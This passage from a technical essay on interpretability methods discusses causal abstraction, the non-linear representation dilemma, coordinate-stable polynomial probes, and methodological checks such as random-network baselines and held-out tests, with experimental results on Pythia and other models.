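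Analysts who allow only linear maps may miss nonlinear codes, but if they allow any map, they can make almost any algorithm fit the model. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. There is no agreed way to decide how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity in the map.

### The reply from causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. Under their definition, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are permitted, and they are willing to permit all invertible ones. Every network that meets the theorem's assumptions then implements every algorithm for its task. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised similar problems for loose definitions of when a physical system carries out a computation.

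Geiger and colleagues think this minimal definition is still useful, because a suitable map lets us control the network through the algorithm's variables, changing one while leaving the others alone. But in the theorem's proof, this control comes from using φ⁻¹ to substitute an activation that gives the required answer. Anyone who can overwrite a whole layer can force an answer this way, whatever the network normally does.

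For the algorithm that copies the first object, multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn the maps that the theorem implies exist. Such networks did learn maps for other algorithms, even on untrained models.

A successful patch is not enough to support a claim about representation. In the account Geiger and colleagues use, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part could misrepresent the property. They hold that an internal variable's meaning depends largely on its causal role. If we choose the map too loosely, we therefore find too many representations. In the circuit with hidden values (a, ab), we could say that the circuit represents b, although it never computes b separately.

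The condition about errors also requires a choice between algorithms. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same. We could say that it compares the objects in each pair and misrepresents this pair. We could also write an algorithm that includes this exception, and then the network's answer would not count as an error. The first algorithm may explain more, even though the second fits the network's behavior better.

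Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs or after further training. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we'd expect the same child to manage pairs of arrows. A map that follows how a system works should extend to such cases, while one that depends on unrelated details probably won't. They cite a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate variables that helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

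This reply preserves causal abstraction as a definition of implementation, but we still can't infer what the network represents from a high IIA alone. That inference also needs evidence of generalisation, which Sutter and colleagues consider crucial too. The reply doesn't provide a general rule for choosing maps. Geiger and colleagues suggest that linear maps may be justified in some cases, and that the right restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task.

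### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the permitted family of probes from a principle. Suppose two networks give the same output scores for every input, and each computes these scores by multiplying its final activations by a matrix. If the activations span the space and both matrices have full rank, an invertible linear map turns one network's final activations into the other's. If the output layer also adds constants, the map can include a shift, which makes it affine.

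The two networks behave identically, so Lee and Kondor require that a probe family can compute the same scores from either network's activations. This means that for every probe f in the family and every invertible affine map g, the family must also contain the probe that applies g and then f. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that all its probes are weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of continuous functions.

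Apart from the family that contains only the zero function, the only families of single-output probes that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some maximum degree. Shifting the input of x² gives (x + b)² = x² + 2bx + b², which is still a polynomial of degree 2. The function |x| fails because each shift moves its kink to a different place, and no finite set of functions can produce all the results. Shifting the input of eˣ only multiplies it by a constant, but rescaling x gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, which also can't all come from a finite set.

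Linear probes with a constant form the degree-1 family. The degree-2 family adds all squares and products of entries, which raises the number of coefficients from 769 to 296,065 for 768-dimensional activations. Allowing only a few products of entries would violate the principle, because x₁x₂ becomes (u² − v²)/2 when we rotate the axes by 45°. Lee and Kondor instead limit the number of products of linear readings, such as (v₁·h)(v₂·h). A linear change of coordinates changes the vectors but not the number of products. Adding constants to the readings and a lower-degree polynomial to the probe makes the family stable under shifts too.

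Several experiments confirmed the mathematics. When Lee and Kondor placed the two exclusive-or variables in a 64-dimensional space, a linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a quadratic probe 100%. They then tested a parity task on a circle that needs polynomials of degree N. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 performed at chance and probes of degree N were at least 98.5% accurate. In a third experiment, they applied 20 random affine maps to simulated activations. A quadratic probe gave the same scores, up to rounding error, after they converted its coefficients to the new coordinates. A probe limited to the same 50 products of entries in every coordinate system failed completely.

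They also tested whether probes could detect whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained 30 linear probes on Pythia activations, applied them to the subject and the verb, and combined the 60 readings in three ways. The table shows how often each combination ranked an agreeing pair above a non-agreeing one.

| Parameters | Linear | Full quadratic | One product, plus linear terms |
|---|---|---|---|
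| 70 million | 73.3% | 81.9% | 90.1% |
| 160 million | 74.0% | 85.5% | 93.0% |
| 410 million | 75.5% | 87.2% | 95.5% |

The full quadratic combination did worse than the single product because it overfitted the training pairs. The products help, but the subjects and verbs came from different sentences. The model never processed them together, so it could not have represented whether they agreed. The probe computed agreement by comparing their grammatical number. The experiment shows that the number of each word is readable, and that a coordinate-stable probe can compute a concept that is not in the model.

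Requiring coordinate stability rules out results that depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, but it doesn't limit how much the probe computes. It allows polynomial probes of any degree, and a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any finite set of labelled points. Lee and Kondor prove the affine relation only for the final layer and note that earlier layers may have different symmetries.

In another experiment, they moved linear probes between real models. They projected activations from Qwen-2.5-7B onto the directions of 11 trained probes, then used unlabelled texts to learn to predict these projections from other models' activations. In Mistral-7B, the transferred probe for jailbreaking (attempts to bypass safety rules) ranked a positive example above a negative one 67% of the time. Four others, including those for toxicity and sentiment, did so 77% to 97% of the time. On a randomly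 initialised model, four of the five scored between 51% and 58% and the fifth scored 63%, so most of the transfer depended on what the models had learned.

### Which errors each restraint catches

Deciding in advance to use only simple maps guards against maps that do the network's computation. In the circuit with hidden values (a, ab), this rules out φ(u, v) = (u, uv). The analyst has to decide before testing, because trying many maps and reporting the best one effectively uses a much larger family of maps. However, linear maps miss codes like the onion representations. They can also mislead, since Makelov and colleagues found that patching a single direction could work even in an MLP with random weights.

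A random-network baseline shows whether a transformation can succeed without training. Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps fitted the two largest trained Pythia models almost perfectly, but the maps fitted untrained versions equally well, so the fit is not evidence of what the models had learned. A trained network can also be harder to decode than a random one, as the two smallest Pythia models were, so a result that fails to beat the baseline doesn't prove that training added nothing. Even when a trained network beats the baseline, it may not follow the proposed algorithm. The map may be doing the computation itself, and training may only have made the map's inputs easier to read.

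Testing on held-out inputs shows whether a map has memorised its training inputs, provided the two sets differ in the right way. The maps on the random Pythia model passed when tested on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names were new. A map that has learned a general method for solving the task may pass even with new names.

An analyst can also hold out whole kinds of intervention from training. For the task with two pairs of objects, the analyst could train the map on patches that change only the first judgement or only the second, then test it on patches that change both. Sutter and colleagues trained on all three kinds of patch, so their scores don't measure how well the map generalises to a new kind. This test should catch a map that works like the answer key in the proof, where the entry for (3, 5) gives no information about the entry for (3, 6), even if inputs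 3, 5 and 6 are all familiar.

The map φ(u, v) = (u, uv) would pass both kinds of held-out test, because it gives the right result for every input and combination of patches. It would probably pass the random-network comparison too, since a random network is unlikely to have the hidden values (a, ab). Of these restraints, only using linear maps would stop an analyst from concluding that the circuit judges the two pairs separately.
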